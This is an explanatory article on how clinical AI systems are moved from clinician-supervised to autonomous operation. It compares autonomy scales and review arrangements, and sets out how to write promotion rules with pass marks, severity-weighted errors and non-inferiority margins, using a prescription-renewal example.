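# Moving Clinical AI from Supervised to Autonomous Operation: Timetables and Safety Criteria

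## What it means to promote a clinical AI system

Clinical AI systems are programs that take part in medical decisions. They read scans, estimate a patient's risk, adjust drug doses or answer requests for prescription refills. Developers and hospitals increasingly introduce them in stages. At first a clinician checks every decision, later only some, and eventually the system acts alone. Each stage has an *autonomy level*, which defines what the system may decide or do and when, if ever, a clinician checks it. Moving to a higher level, with less checking or more permitted actions, is a *promotion*, and moving back is a *demotion*.

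Some promotion rules require only that the system reach a certain date or number of cases, while others require evidence that it meets a certain standard of safety first.

### One renewal request under four arrangements

A 58-year-old woman has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, at the same dose for four years. Her tablets run out in nine days and she asks for a renewal, the type of request Utah's prescription-renewal pilot handles. An AI system reviews her record and finds a steady dose and good blood-pressure readings, but it misses last week's blood test, which showed a high potassium level that lisinopril can raise further. A careful doctor would hold the renewal and investigate, but how the system is supervised determines whether a doctor sees the request in time.

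Suppose first that the AI only advises. The doctor opens the request, sees the record alongside a suggestion to renew, and decides for herself. She has to go through the chart anyway, so she may well spot the potassium result.

Under *review before action*, the AI makes the decision and prepares the prescription, and a clinician approves each decision before it takes effect. This can weaken the patient's protection even though a clinician still signs off on everything. The doctor is now confirming a finished answer, with perhaps forty more in the queue, and may develop *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

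Under *review after action*, the prescription goes to the pharmacy at once, and the doctor checks all the prescriptions or a sample of them the next day. If she finds a mistake, she telephones the patient. A day's delay probably matters little for a tablet the patient already takes, but it would matter a great deal for an infusion in intensive care.

Finally, the AI may act with only occasional checks, say on one decision in fifty. There is then a 2% chance that a doctor looks at this renewal. The patient's main protection is *escalation*, in which the AI hands a case to a clinician. Escalation fails here because nothing in the system has detected the missing result.

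The software can be the same in all four arrangements. Before any of them begins, it can also run in *shadow mode*, handling real requests with its output hidden from patients and clinicians, so that evaluators can compare its decisions with the doctors' own. The usual measure is *concordance*, the share of cases in which the AI and a reviewing clinician reach the same decision. Each arrangement can be limited to an *operating scope*, the set of tasks, patients, settings and actions it covers. For example, the AI might renew lisinopril at an unchanged dose under review after action, while the doctor still decides every change of dose. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes dividing cases into groups, with the AI acting alone on some and only assisting with the rest.

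### The scales and what they classify

Medical scales of autonomy borrow heavily from the scale for cars. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* explains that these levels are based on the roles of the driver, the automation system and the other components of the vehicle. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, highlights the scheme's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions within which a level holds. A car that steers itself on a motorway may not be able to do so in a town. Shujaat adapts the domain for dentistry to include the type of patient, the procedure, the contraindications and the time within which a dentist can still reverse a step.

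Bitterman and colleagues (2020) built their autonomy scale around risk. *Defining autonomy in medical AI* reports that the scale was meant to inform regulation and clinical evaluation. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), who criticise the scale in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, list its five levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* distinguishes the levels by who monitors and responds to medical events, whether a backup exists, and how specific the algorithm's operating context is. Verdicchio and Perin argue against fully automated systems in medicine on the grounds that only humans can bear responsibility for harm.

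*Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) also treats responsibility as central. Its Level 0 is standard care without AI, which serves as the baseline for judging the performance of the higher levels. The paper illustrates those levels with an AI for drug dosing. At Level 1, clinicians can see the AI's recommendation and may ignore it. At Level 2, the AI changes the dose while doctors continually check. At Level 3, nobody watches continuously, and the AI alerts a human when it is uncertain. Level 4 has no human backup, and the paper doubts that it would ever be desirable in healthcare. The final decision passes from human to machine between Levels 2 and 3, so from Level 3 the system must recognise when its own output may be wrong, which did not happen in the lisinopril error.

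The American Medical Association (AMA) classifies AI software by its output. It maintains the codes with which American doctors report and bill for their services, and its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sets out how applicants for a new code should describe an AI product. Assistive software presents clinically relevant data without deriving a score or a conclusion. Augmentative software derives a new quantity, such as a risk score, that contributes to managing the patient. Autonomous software interprets the data itself and has three levels. At Level I, it recommends a diagnosis or treatment that a physician must accept or reject. At Level II, the physician gets a reasonable opportunity to stop an impending action. At Level III, the software starts the treatment itself and continues unless somebody intervenes. AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*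 counts 43 codes classified under this scheme, up from one in 2021.

The newest of these scales comes from *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, July 2026), a survey of medical imaging agents, which are systems that plan a task and use other software to carry it out. An assisted agent (Level 1) answers explicit queries, and a clinician confirms every decision. A cooperative agent (Level 2) breaks a task into parts and works through them unprompted, and a clinician reviews the result before anyone acts on it. A fully autonomous agent (Level 3) runs the whole workflow and calls a human only for exceptions.

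| Scale | Levels | What decides the level | Where a renewal awaiting a doctor's approval falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE driving automation | 0 to 5 | How driver, system and vehicle share the work | No close counterpart |
| Bitterman and colleagues | Five, from data presentation to full automation | Who monitors and responds, what backup exists, how specific the context is | Clinical decision support |
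| Festor and colleagues | 0 to 4 | Who makes the final decision and how closely a human watches | Level 1 |
| AMA | Assistive, augmentative, autonomous I to III | What the software puts out and what follows from it | Autonomous, Level I |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 to 3 | How much of the workflow the agent runs unprompted | Level 1 or 2 |

As the last column shows, a system that cannot send a prescription without a doctor's approval ranks one step above "no AI" for Festor and colleagues, but in the top class of the AMA scheme. A vendor could truthfully call this system autonomous, but a hospital that took the word to mean "works without a doctor" would misunderstand the product.

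Disagreements about the top of the scale have a similar source. According to Zhu and colleagues, no current system fully reaches their Level 3, yet *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* places IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, at full automation. They can both be right, because IDx-DR does one narrow job on its own, whereas Zhu and colleagues' Level 3 runs from checking image quality through diagnosis and reporting to booking the follow-up. A level therefore means little without a stated operating scope. Festor and colleagues likewise tie every level to a task and an environment. Shujaat goes further and classifies single functions instead of devices, since one product may perceive, plan and act at three different levels.

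### Forms of clinician review

"A doctor stays in the loop" can describe very different kinds of work for the doctor. One way to tell them apart is to ask what happens to the patient's prescription if the doctor does nothing.

Under review before action, a prescription waits until a human approves it. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* describes this as drafting for sign-off. Its conditions include that the software keeps every version and edit for audit and clearly separates drafts from approved text. The survey also describes a looser form, execution with gates, in which the agent acts by itself within narrow permissions. Each action must first pass a set of fixed rules, and a human authorises only the high-risk ones. For example, the agent might prescribe an unchanged dose of lisinopril by itself, while an opioid request would need human authorisation. The safety of this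 design depends largely on the judgment of whoever wrote the list of high-risk actions.

At the AMA's autonomous Level II, the system acts unless the doctor objects. For example, she receives an alert that a renewal will go out at four o'clock, and it goes out unless she stops it. This may work about as well as prior approval on a quiet day. But if she is ill or swamped, prior approval delays patients, while the veto window lets every error through. Moving from prior approval to a veto window is therefore a promotion, even if the same doctor looks at the same screen.

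Continuous supervision is possible where one clinician attends one patient. Festor and colleagues give the example of systems that adjust sedation during surgery while an anaesthetist stands by, ready to take over. Nobody could watch thousands of renewals this way, so the choices are backup on request, which relies on the system to escalate the right cases, and review after action. The AMA's autonomous Level III involves review after action, in which a physician judges over several interventions whether the treatment is reaching its goals. Such a review can reveal that a system renews too freely, but too late for some of the patients whose cases revealed the problem.

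Because these choices are partly independent, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting autonomy along four dimensions: what a robot can sense, plan or carry out; what the AI can recommend; how far the work proceeds without human input; and who approves the work, overrides it and is accountable for it. This is clumsier than a single number, but it would have prevented the confusion over the word "autonomous".

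### What the scales leave out

These scales let a hospital classify its renewal system's current level of autonomy, but they don't specify what would justify moving it to a higher level. Weber and Taneja (2026) make this criticism in *The Digital Apprentice*, writing that autonomy taxonomies "assign tiers but leave transition machinery unspecified."

Proposals written specifically for staged autonomy leave the criteria for promotion partly undefined. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) argues that a clinical system must earn its autonomy, and describes three levels: monitoring and alerting, recommendations under review, and limited direct participation in operations. Moving to the second level requires confirmed reliability, and moving to the third requires convincing evidence of safe and stable behaviour. The paper gives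 no numerical threshold for either. One hospital could accept 95% agreement with its doctors as convincing and another could require 99.9%, and both would be following the framework. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for coordinating clinical work, is more specific about what to measure. It grants autonomy separately for each combination of task, care pathway version and hospital unit. It calls for stable rates of safety interceptions and few reversed actions, and downgrades the system when it breaches set thresholds. Anyone applying these criteria would still have to decide how stable the interception rate must be and how many reversals are acceptable.

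A more basic reason a scale cannot supply the missing rule is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, as Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to act without its user, and grade it by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A highly capable agent can have low autonomy because it must consult its user before every step, while a simple one can run unattended for months on an easy task. Improving a clinical system's accuracy therefore does not by itself promote the system. Somebody has to decide to promote it, and can decide well or badly.

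Feng and colleagues also sketch a way of connecting the two, which they call an assisted evaluation. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no human help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it qualifies for the highest level. If it falls short, they add a little human involvement, such as approvals, and run the tasks again, until the agent reaches that rate with help. The level therefore depends on a measurement, the least human involvement that still gives acceptable performance. For medicine the procedure has an obvious gap, because a success rate counts all failures alike, and needlessly refusing to renew lisinopril is a far smaller failure than approving a renewal that causes cardiac arrest.

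### Schedules and safety criteria

A *schedule* is a promotion rule that a system satisfies by reaching a set date or number of cases, whatever its results. A *safety criterion* is a promotion rule that a system satisfies only when its measured performance passes a number fixed beforehand, called the *pass mark*.

A rule that promotes a system once doctors have reviewed 500 renewals is a schedule. People easily mistake it for a safety criterion because a case count sounds like evidence. The rule ensures that doctors have 500 opportunities to notice problems, but promotion doesn't depend on what they find. A system with one serious error in those 500 cases would qualify at the same point as a system with forty.

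A sensible supervisor probably wouldn't promote a system with forty serious errors. But that supervisor would be applying an unwritten safety criterion and setting the pass mark after seeing the results, when the contract, the staffing plan and the press release may all depend on promotion. Fixing the maximum number of errors in advance prevents people who already need a particular answer from deciding afterwards whether twelve errors, or six, are too many.

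A pass mark alone can promote a system on too little evidence. Under the rule "promote when *x*/*n* is at most 0.5%", a system qualifies after a single correct renewal, because its error rate is then zero. The rule should therefore also require a minimum number of cases, for example "promote when *n* is at least 500 and *x*/*n* is at most 0.5%", which allows two serious errors in exactly 500 cases. This combined rule is a safety criterion, because no number of cases satisfies it unless the error rate is low enough. The minimum of 500 is only an illustration, and choosing the right number is a statistical question.

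A rule that promotes a system when it reaches the pass mark or after twelve months, whichever comes first, guarantees promotion by month twelve, however badly the system performs. A deadline can instead end the trial if the system has not passed within twelve months. This limits cost and delay without promoting a system that has not passed.

Weber and Taneja, who work at the software company Pheo, give a full promotion rule of the combined kind, though for AI agents in professional work generally rather than medicine in particular. They divide an agent's outputs for one skill into successive windows of equal size and calculate the correction rate for each window, which is the share of outputs that a human had to correct. To be promoted, the agent must have a current correction rate that is lower than it was three windows earlier and no higher than a fixed ceiling. Where a validated quality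 score exists, a set proportion of outputs must also clear a threshold on that score. A human must then authorise the promotion on the record. Demotion is automatic and occurs when corrections rise above another fixed limit or the agent's inputs become too unfamiliar.

Suppose a hospital applies the rule to renewals in windows of 200 decisions. Doctors correct 16 decisions in the first window, then 9, then 5, then 3, so the correction rate falls from 8% to 1.5%. With a ceiling of 2%, the fourth window satisfies both conditions on corrections. However, a system that needed no corrections in any window would never qualify, because its correction rate could not fall. A hospital using the rule would therefore have to waive the requirement for improvement once the rate is low enough.

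A more serious difficulty, which Weber and Taneja raise, is that a falling correction rate can mean either that the system has improved or that the reviewers have stopped reading. They recommend monitoring the reviewers too, with occasional planted test cases. Their pilot does not show whether the rule works, because no agent was considered for promotion. It used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with a language model as judge, to measure the quality of outputs and how well that quality recovered after a change of topic.

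### What registered trials test

If promotion is to be based on evidence, it helps to know which levels researchers are studying. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) identified 8,532 AI-related studies in the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov up to the end of April 2026. The totals are approximate because language models did most of the sorting from the registry's free text.

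Rokach uses four levels of autonomy: silent observation, advice to clinicians, systems embedded in the workflow through alerts and automatic prioritising, and semi-autonomous systems that change treatment without a mandatory review of each decision. The analysis gives a total only for the semi-autonomous level, but a parallel classification by stage of evidence covers much of the rest. In 3,259 studies (38%), researchers ran the AI on existing data, which tests none of these levels. Another 1,802 (21%) used what amounts to silent observation. The largest group, 3,368 (39%), tested recommendations to clinicians or patients.

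Rokach counts 184 trials at the semi-autonomous level, about 2% of the total. The classification by stage found only six. Rokach attributes the discrepancy to inconsistent wording in the registry, and the larger figure is more reliable. Even 184 probably undercounts the systems that act without a clinician's approval, because the definition covers only those that directly adjust a physiological treatment, such as an infusion rate or a ventilator setting. It would exclude an AI that renewed prescriptions entirely by itself. Automated order entry belongs one level down, among the embedded systems, and nobody knows how many of those work without prior review.

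Between 125 and 130 of the 184 trials concern automatic insulin control in diabetes. Most of the others deal with anaesthesia, breathing support, blood pressure during surgery or nerve stimulation. In one randomised trial, an AI that learns from patients' responses doses the anaesthetic ciprofol during surgical abortions, with no anaesthetist involved in the dosing decisions. Rokach observes that closed-loop systems have come into use where a steady physiological signal can guide them. If the insulin dose is wrong, the glucose reading soon shows it and the system corrects itself. The lisinopril renewal has no such signal, so potassium can rise unnoticed for weeks between blood tests. The good record of automated insulin, built over more than two decades, is therefore weak evidence for letting an AI renew prescriptions alone, or make most other decisions whose results reach the system late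 or not at all.

The studies in the registry are also limited by their size. The median study enrolled 193 participants, and 35% enrolled fewer than 100. If a renewal system made a dangerous mistake once in every 500 requests, there would be about a two-in-three chance that a trial of 193 requests would include none.

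## Writing the promotion rule: scope, measures and pass marks

A sensible pass mark depends on which requests the system will handle, what can go wrong with them and what happens to them now. For example, whether one dangerous mistake in 500 renewals would be an improvement or a step backwards depends on whether a clinic's doctors currently make three or almost none. The drafters of a promotion rule should therefore fix the operating scope first, then list the hazards, choose measures that would detect them, set the pass marks against a named comparator, and write down what happens if the system misses a pass mark.

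### Fixing the scope

A hospital should promote one task for one group of patients, rather than a vendor's whole product. Suppose a prescription-renewal system handles 1,000 requests, of which 950 are for blood-pressure tablets and 50 are for warfarin, a blood thinner that needs regular blood tests. It makes no errors on the tablets and four on warfarin. Its overall error rate is 0.4%, so a hospital with a pass mark of 0.5% would promote the whole product, even though it gets 8% of the warfarin requests wrong.

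*Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument more generally. It describes each use of a clinical AI by eight features, including the condition, the care setting, the task and the authority the AI holds. These features can combine in billions of ways, and the paper argues that good performance in one combination is minimal evidence about performance in another. In one example, a system that monitors a heart patient through a wearable patch covers at least seven combinations, from reading the signal by itself to sending an ambulance once a clinician confirms.

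Taken literally, this would make promotion impossible, because nobody can run a billion trials. The paper is also theoretical and doesn't measure how much performance carries over between similar uses. In practice a hospital has to group cases by their hazards. Lisinopril and ramipril are closely related and can both raise potassium, so evidence for one could reasonably count for the other, while warfarin needs its own. Evidence from another hospital calls for more caution. Safavi-Naini and colleagues cite an analysis of radiology AI in which fewer than 6% of externally validated models kept their original performance.

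Some tasks may be unsuitable for promotion at any level of measured performance. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes sorting the tasks in a workflow into four tiers by clinical risk, urgency, how easily somebody can verify the output and how much the task depends on a physician's knowledge of the context. Physicians keep the tasks in the most restricted tier. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, similarly limits clinical actions to the second-lowest of its six autonomy levels, where the robot is at most an instrument under continuous supervision. A limit like this can remain in place after the evidence for it is out of date, but raising it requires an open change of policy, which is safer than letting a system gradually exceed it by accumulating cases.

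The rule must also specify what checks that a request is in scope. A hospital might exclude patients with high potassium, but if the AI that overlooked the potassium result also applies the exclusion, the exclusion fails too. A fixed query of the laboratory database, separate from the AI, would be a better check.

### Delegation criteria

A scope can divide cases within a single task. Jia and colleagues propose *delegation criteria* that assign each case to one of three pathways: the AI decides alone, a clinician decides alone, or a clinician sees the AI's prediction and then decides. Drafters first judge whether the task suits this approach. Jia and colleagues think image analysis and laboratory work suit it better than intensive care, where patients vary and change quickly. Drafters then define the exact inputs, outputs and patients, and finally weigh five other factors together. Jia and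 colleagues apply the method to COBIx, an AI tool that classifies biopsies of the large bowel.

| Factor | Question for the drafters | Answer for COBIx |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | What inputs, outputs and patients does the tool cover? | Stained slides of colon and rectal biopsies from adults |
| Clinical context | What relevant facts can the tool not take into account? | A transplant history or an abnormal endoscopy sends the case to a pathologist |
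| Criticality | Which outputs matter most to the patient? | A pathologist reads every biopsy that the tool classes as abnormal |
| AI confidence | Does a high score reliably mean a correct answer? | Only confident "normal" results can go out without review |
| AI failure modes | Where does the tool often err within its scope? | If it struggles with a particular infection, suspected cases go to a pathologist |
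| Human failure modes | Where do clinicians often err? | Not used, because pathologists' difficulties here are varied and poorly defined |

Between 30% and 40% of these biopsies are normal, so the AI-only pathway could handle many of them. A biopsy qualifies only if COBIx classifies the tissue as normal with high confidence and the doctor who performed the endoscopy also saw nothing wrong. Otherwise, a pathologist reads the slide. Requiring both is a stronger safeguard than relying on the software's confidence alone, because the endoscopist looked at the bowel directly and is unlikely to make the same mistakes.

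Some evidence supports dividing cases this way. Jia and colleagues cite a retrospective breast-screening study by Leibig and colleagues, in which splitting cases by AI confidence raised sensitivity by 2.6% and specificity by 1.0% over unaided radiologists. But they report no trial of their own COBIx workflow, and three of them declare ties to Histofy, a company two of them co-founded.

The criteria determine where a case goes, but not when the AI-only pathway is safe enough to open. Jia and colleagues give 0.9 as an example of a high confidence score, meaning the model is right 90% of the time. If a hospital released "normal" reports at exactly that score, one in ten would be wrong. Jia and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by studying its effect on screening errors, which leaves the hospital to decide how many missed cancers to accept.

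They also caution against overestimating the benefit. The AI probably takes the cases pathologists finish fastest, so removing 30% of biopsies saves less than 30% of their time. Trainees also lose the normal cases they use to learn what normal tissue looks like.

### From hazards to measures

For prescription renewals, the obvious hazard is that a patient receives a drug she should no longer take. She may also receive the wrong dose, or go without a drug she needs because the AI refused or delayed the request. If the AI escalates too many requests, clinicians may start to skim them. Each hazard on the list needs a measure that would reveal it.

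Two recent evaluations suggest paying particular attention to what an AI leaves out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A hospital that audited only the prescriptions its AI had sent would miss omissions such as a blood test the AI should have requested and didn't.

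*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also found that omissions were prominent. The study replayed 96 cardiology admissions from a Chinese teaching hospital in stages, giving seven AI systems only the evidence available at each point. Among the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The figure was 76.2% on American admissions and 39.6% on a public set of cases, with four systems tested on each. No patient was treated on the AI's advice, so these figures reflect judgments of potential harm. Still, a promotion rule that scores only the final answer will miss much of the danger when an AI works through several steps.

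Before promotion, a hospital can often measure only potential harm, because the doctor who approves every prescription stops many of the AI's errors before they hurt patients. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) lists several established scales that a hospital could use. The World Health Organization's scale grades harm that has occurred, from none to death. A scale by Dean and Barber grades medication errors whose outcome is unknown, so it fits supervised renewals better.

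The rule should also specify who grades errors and how, because the method affects how many count as severe. Wu and colleagues classed an error as severe only if all three physician raters agreed, and otherwise moved it down a grade. This reduces noise when ranking models. In a promotion rule, however, an error that two of three doctors considered severe would count as moderate, so a cautious hospital might use the majority grade instead.

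Software can do some of the grading. Wu and colleagues' automated grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, with scores of 0.80 and 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues' AI judge, however, differed most from clinicians on potential harm. The results probably differ because Wu's grader only matched recommendations to a list that physicians had already graded, while Chen's had to judge the harm itself. A hospital could therefore use software to look for known errors, but clinicians should grade new ones.

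### Why concordance is not enough

Concordance is the easiest measure to collect, because the reviewing doctor's decision is already on record and nobody has to establish who was right. It can overstate or understate the system's accuracy.

Judging an AI by how often it agrees with physicians can make a good system look bad. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) covers 461 virtual urgent-care visits. The AI and the treating physician agreed in only 56.8% of them, partly because agreement required a match on diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals together. Expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations better in 20.8% of visits and the physician's better in 11.3%. They judged 2.8% of the AI's recommendations potentially harmful, compared with 4.6% of the physicians' decisions.

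These results call for some caution because the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health, which makes the system, also funded the study and supplied staff for the reviews, and the sample left out 133 visits in which the AI had withheld its advice because it was unsure. But even if the AI was only as good as the physicians, a pass mark of 95% concordance would have wrongly blocked it for disagreeing with them.

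Concordance can also make a dangerous system look safe. Two hypothetical renewal systems each handle the same 1,000 requests. A doctor should look into 100 of them, and the other 900 are safe to renew. For now, we assume the reviewing doctor is always right.

| Result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision as the doctor | 960 | 960 |
| Unnecessary escalations | 36 | 10 |
| Missed escalations, moderate potential harm | 3 | 18 |
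| Missed escalations, severe potential harm | 1 | 12 |
| Concordance | 96% | 96% |
| Share of necessary escalations missed | 4% | 30% |
| Share of escalations that were necessary | 73% | 88% |
| Severity-weighted error | 84 | 442 |

Systems A and B both have 96% concordance, but B makes 12 times as many potentially severe errors. B's errors are mostly renewals of drugs it should have questioned, while A mostly errs by sending safe requests to the doctor unnecessarily.

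The *severity-weighted error* in the last row separates them. It adds up the errors, each weighted by its seriousness. The table uses Wu and colleagues' weights of 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe errors, and treats an unnecessary escalation as mild. System A therefore scores 36 + (3 × 8) + 24 = 84.

A weighted total can still hide severe errors. If System C made three severe errors and no others, its score would be 72, better than System A's, and its concordance would be 99.7%, even though it made three times as many severe errors as System A. Wu and colleagues chose their weights for giving stable rankings of models, and did not ask patients whether one severe harm is as bad as 24 minor delays. A rule that uses a weighted score should therefore also set a separate limit on severe errors.

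Missed and unnecessary escalations also need separate limits, because a system can reduce one by increasing the other. Escalating every request prevents missed escalations but saves no work. If a system escalates only the most blatant cases, nearly all of its escalations will be necessary, so it will score well on the measure on which System B beats System A, even if it misses many less obvious cases.

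Doctors can be wrong too. If a tired doctor approves the lisinopril renewal despite the high potassium, her agreement with the AI still counts as a success under concordance, so reviewers have to examine agreements as well. In Zeltzer and colleagues' study, reviewers examined all 199 visits on which the AI and the physician disagreed and a random 85 of the 262 on which they agreed, with the sampled agreements weighted more heavily to account for those left out. Sampling saves effort, but it can easily miss a rare severe error.

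Patient outcomes, such as hospital admissions for high potassium, come closest to what matters, but they are rare and slow to appear, and many have causes other than the renewal. There will seldom be enough of them to justify the first promotion, though they can show whether a promotion has done harm.

Finally, an average can conceal poor performance in one group. Suppose that three of System A's four missed escalations occurred among 50 patients with kidney disease. The miss rate would be 6% in that group and about 0.1% in everybody else. *ClinGuard* lists gaps between subgroups as something to monitor after autonomy begins, but a hospital can also require the system to pass in the worst-served group before promotion. In a small group, three errors may cluster by chance, and a lack of errors may only reflect the small number of cases. It is therefore prudent to keep a group under the existing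 supervision until it has enough cases of its own.

### Pass marks and usual care

Suppose doctors at a clinic make four potentially severe renewal errors per 1,000 requests. The clinic could set an *absolute pass mark* for the AI, such as no more than two per 1,000. This is easy to understand and does not require measuring the doctors' error rate. But the clinic would then reject an AI that makes three errors per 1,000, and patients would continue to rely on doctors who make four.

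The clinic could instead require the AI to do better than usual care. This protects patients, but an AI that is exactly as safe as the doctors would probably never pass, even if it answered in minutes.

Medicine has a standard compromise for such cases, the *non-inferiority* comparison. It sets a margin, the largest shortfall against usual care that people are prepared to tolerate, and asks whether the evidence rules out anything worse. For errors, the condition is

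*upper 95% confidence limit of (AI error rate − usual-care error rate) < margin*

Failing to find a difference between the AI and the doctors is not enough for the AI to pass, because the trial may be too small to exclude an unacceptable difference. Suppose the margin is one severe error per 1,000, and the AI and the doctors make errors at the same rate in a large trial. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.8 fewer to 0.8 more per 1,000, so the AI passes. In a small trial with the same observed rates, the interval might run from three fewer to three more, and the AI would fail.

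FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the American drug regulator, shows how to derive a margin. The first step is to estimate M1, the whole effect of the existing treatment. Clinical judgment then sets a smaller M2, the largest acceptable loss of that effect. When the FDA assessed reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack, the comparator was an older drug, streptokinase. Past trials showed that streptokinase reduced mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1, which became M1. The agency decided that a new drug must keep at least half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The trial ruled out an increase in mortality larger than M2, and the FDA approved reteplase.

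That guidance covers effectiveness and expressly excludes safety. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) covers "non-inferior safety", for which the margin should reflect an acceptable increase in risk. Both documents concern medicines, but several of their points apply directly to AI.

The EMA draft strongly discourages changing the margin after the trial, and calls it bad practice to choose an arbitrary margin so that a feasible trial can meet it. If a hospital can collect only 500 cases and its margin requires more, it should therefore accept that it can't yet justify promotion rather than widen the margin to make 500 cases enough.

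A vendor may also argue that faster renewals justify a wider margin. The FDA allows a wider margin (M2) if the new drug has been shown to have an important advantage, whereas the EMA draft doesn't allow one to be justified at the planning stage by an assumed advantage. The EMA's stricter approach seems right for AI, since a vendor can always promise speed. If faster renewals mean that patients go without tablets less often, the trial can measure that separately, and decision-makers can weigh it against the errors.

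Sloppiness is a particular danger in a non-inferiority trial because it tends to make the two options look alike, which is the result the developer wants. In an ordinary trial meant to show that a treatment is better, it tends to hide the benefit. If the reviewers of renewals overlook most mistakes, both the AI and the doctors will seem almost perfect. Planting cases with known errors shows whether the reviewers would notice a difference.

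Each new version should also be compared with the same baseline, the care that patients received before the AI. If each version only has to be non-inferior to the last, with a margin of one severe error per 1,000, four promotions could raise the clinic's rate from four per 1,000 to eight without any single comparison failing.

### Who should choose the margin

If a health system processes 50,000 renewals a year, a margin of one per 1,000 allows for up to 50 additional errors a year that could cause severe harm. Statisticians can design a test for that difference, but they have no special authority to say that it is acceptable.

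The EMA draft recommends consulting experts in the field or patient representatives, especially where clinical evidence is sparse. Safavi-Naini and colleagues want a consensus that draws on clinical expertise, patients' perspectives, regulatory requirements and the institution's risk tolerance. Developers have a commercial reason to prefer a wide margin. Doctors may have their own reasons, either to shed tedious work or to keep it. Patients are harmed by both errors and delays, so they have the strongest claim to a say, though those who can't get an appointment may choose differently from those who see a doctor easily.

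Members of the public seem willing to make such distinctions. In *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, participants thought oversight should depend on the risk. One wanted a human always involved in critical fields such as healthcare, but accepted that lower-stakes systems might work independently if people could still intervene. Opinions like these don't provide a numerical threshold, but a panel that includes patients could set one if it sees the trade-off in concrete terms, such as 50 possible severe errors against a given number of days without medication. The panel should set the threshold before anyone sees the AI's results.

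### When usual care is poor or absent

A non-inferiority test is easier to pass when the comparator is weak. If a clinic's doctors make 20 severe errors per 1,000 cases, an AI that also makes 20 could pass. An absolute limit of two per 1,000 would prevent this, but it would also block an AI that makes ten, even though using that AI would halve the number of severe errors.

The AI should be compared with what else the clinic could realistically do. If a pharmacist could check the renewals and bring the rate down to five, the AI should be judged against the pharmacist. If no better option exists, there is a good case for using the AI that makes ten, with as much checking as the clinic can manage and a date for reconsidering the decision. Its approval should not transfer to clinics with better care.

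Sometimes the alternative to AI advice is no care at all. Wu and colleagues included a "Do Nothing" option in their benchmark and found that it could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any AI model they evaluated. They conclude that anyone judging AI advice should ask "compared with what?" The benchmark somewhat exaggerates the danger of doing nothing, because it includes only cases in which a doctor chose to consult a specialist and leaves out the many everyday complaints that get better by themselves.

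Where there is no usual care, the AI should have to be clearly better than no care, not just non-inferior to it. The FDA guidance explains that similarity to an ineffective comparator is no evidence that a new drug works, and the same reasoning applies to AI. The AI should also have to stay within an absolute limit on the harm its own actions could cause, because a bad prescription could harm a patient who would have recovered untreated.

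### If the system misses a mark

The simplest consequence of failing is that the system stays at its current autonomy level. The rule should also fix the number of attempts in advance and require new cases for each one. If an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

If a system fails because of its errors in patients with kidney disease, excluding those patients from its scope may be the right response. But the developer has then chosen the new scope by looking at the results, and almost any system will pass if the developer excludes enough of its failures. The system should have to pass within the narrower scope on cases that weren't used to choose that scope.

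### Two published designs

The staged-authority framework that Zabolotnii and colleagues published in April 2026 gives an AI assistant more authority at each of three levels. The assistant compares the output of a core set of fixed clinical rules with the patient's circumstances. Doubtful cases pass from cheaper AI models to more capable ones, and the riskiest or least certain go to a human. The assistant flags problems at the first level, proposes wording and prioritises cases under review at the second, and takes part directly in a few defined tasks at the third.

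The framework proposes 16 measures, using ideas from metrology, the science of measurement. They include the share of AI outputs that reviewers change, the gap between the AI's confidence and its accuracy, and the share of its actions that stay within its permitted autonomy. The last is especially useful for a promotion rule, because a system that already exceeds its limits should not be given wider ones.

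However, the list seriously lacks any measure of missed escalations or harm to patients, though it includes the share of escalations that were necessary, the measure that favoured System B. Zabolotnii and colleagues present the measures as a starting point for later validation and for setting acceptable values. Their framework is conceptual, and they report no clinical test of it.

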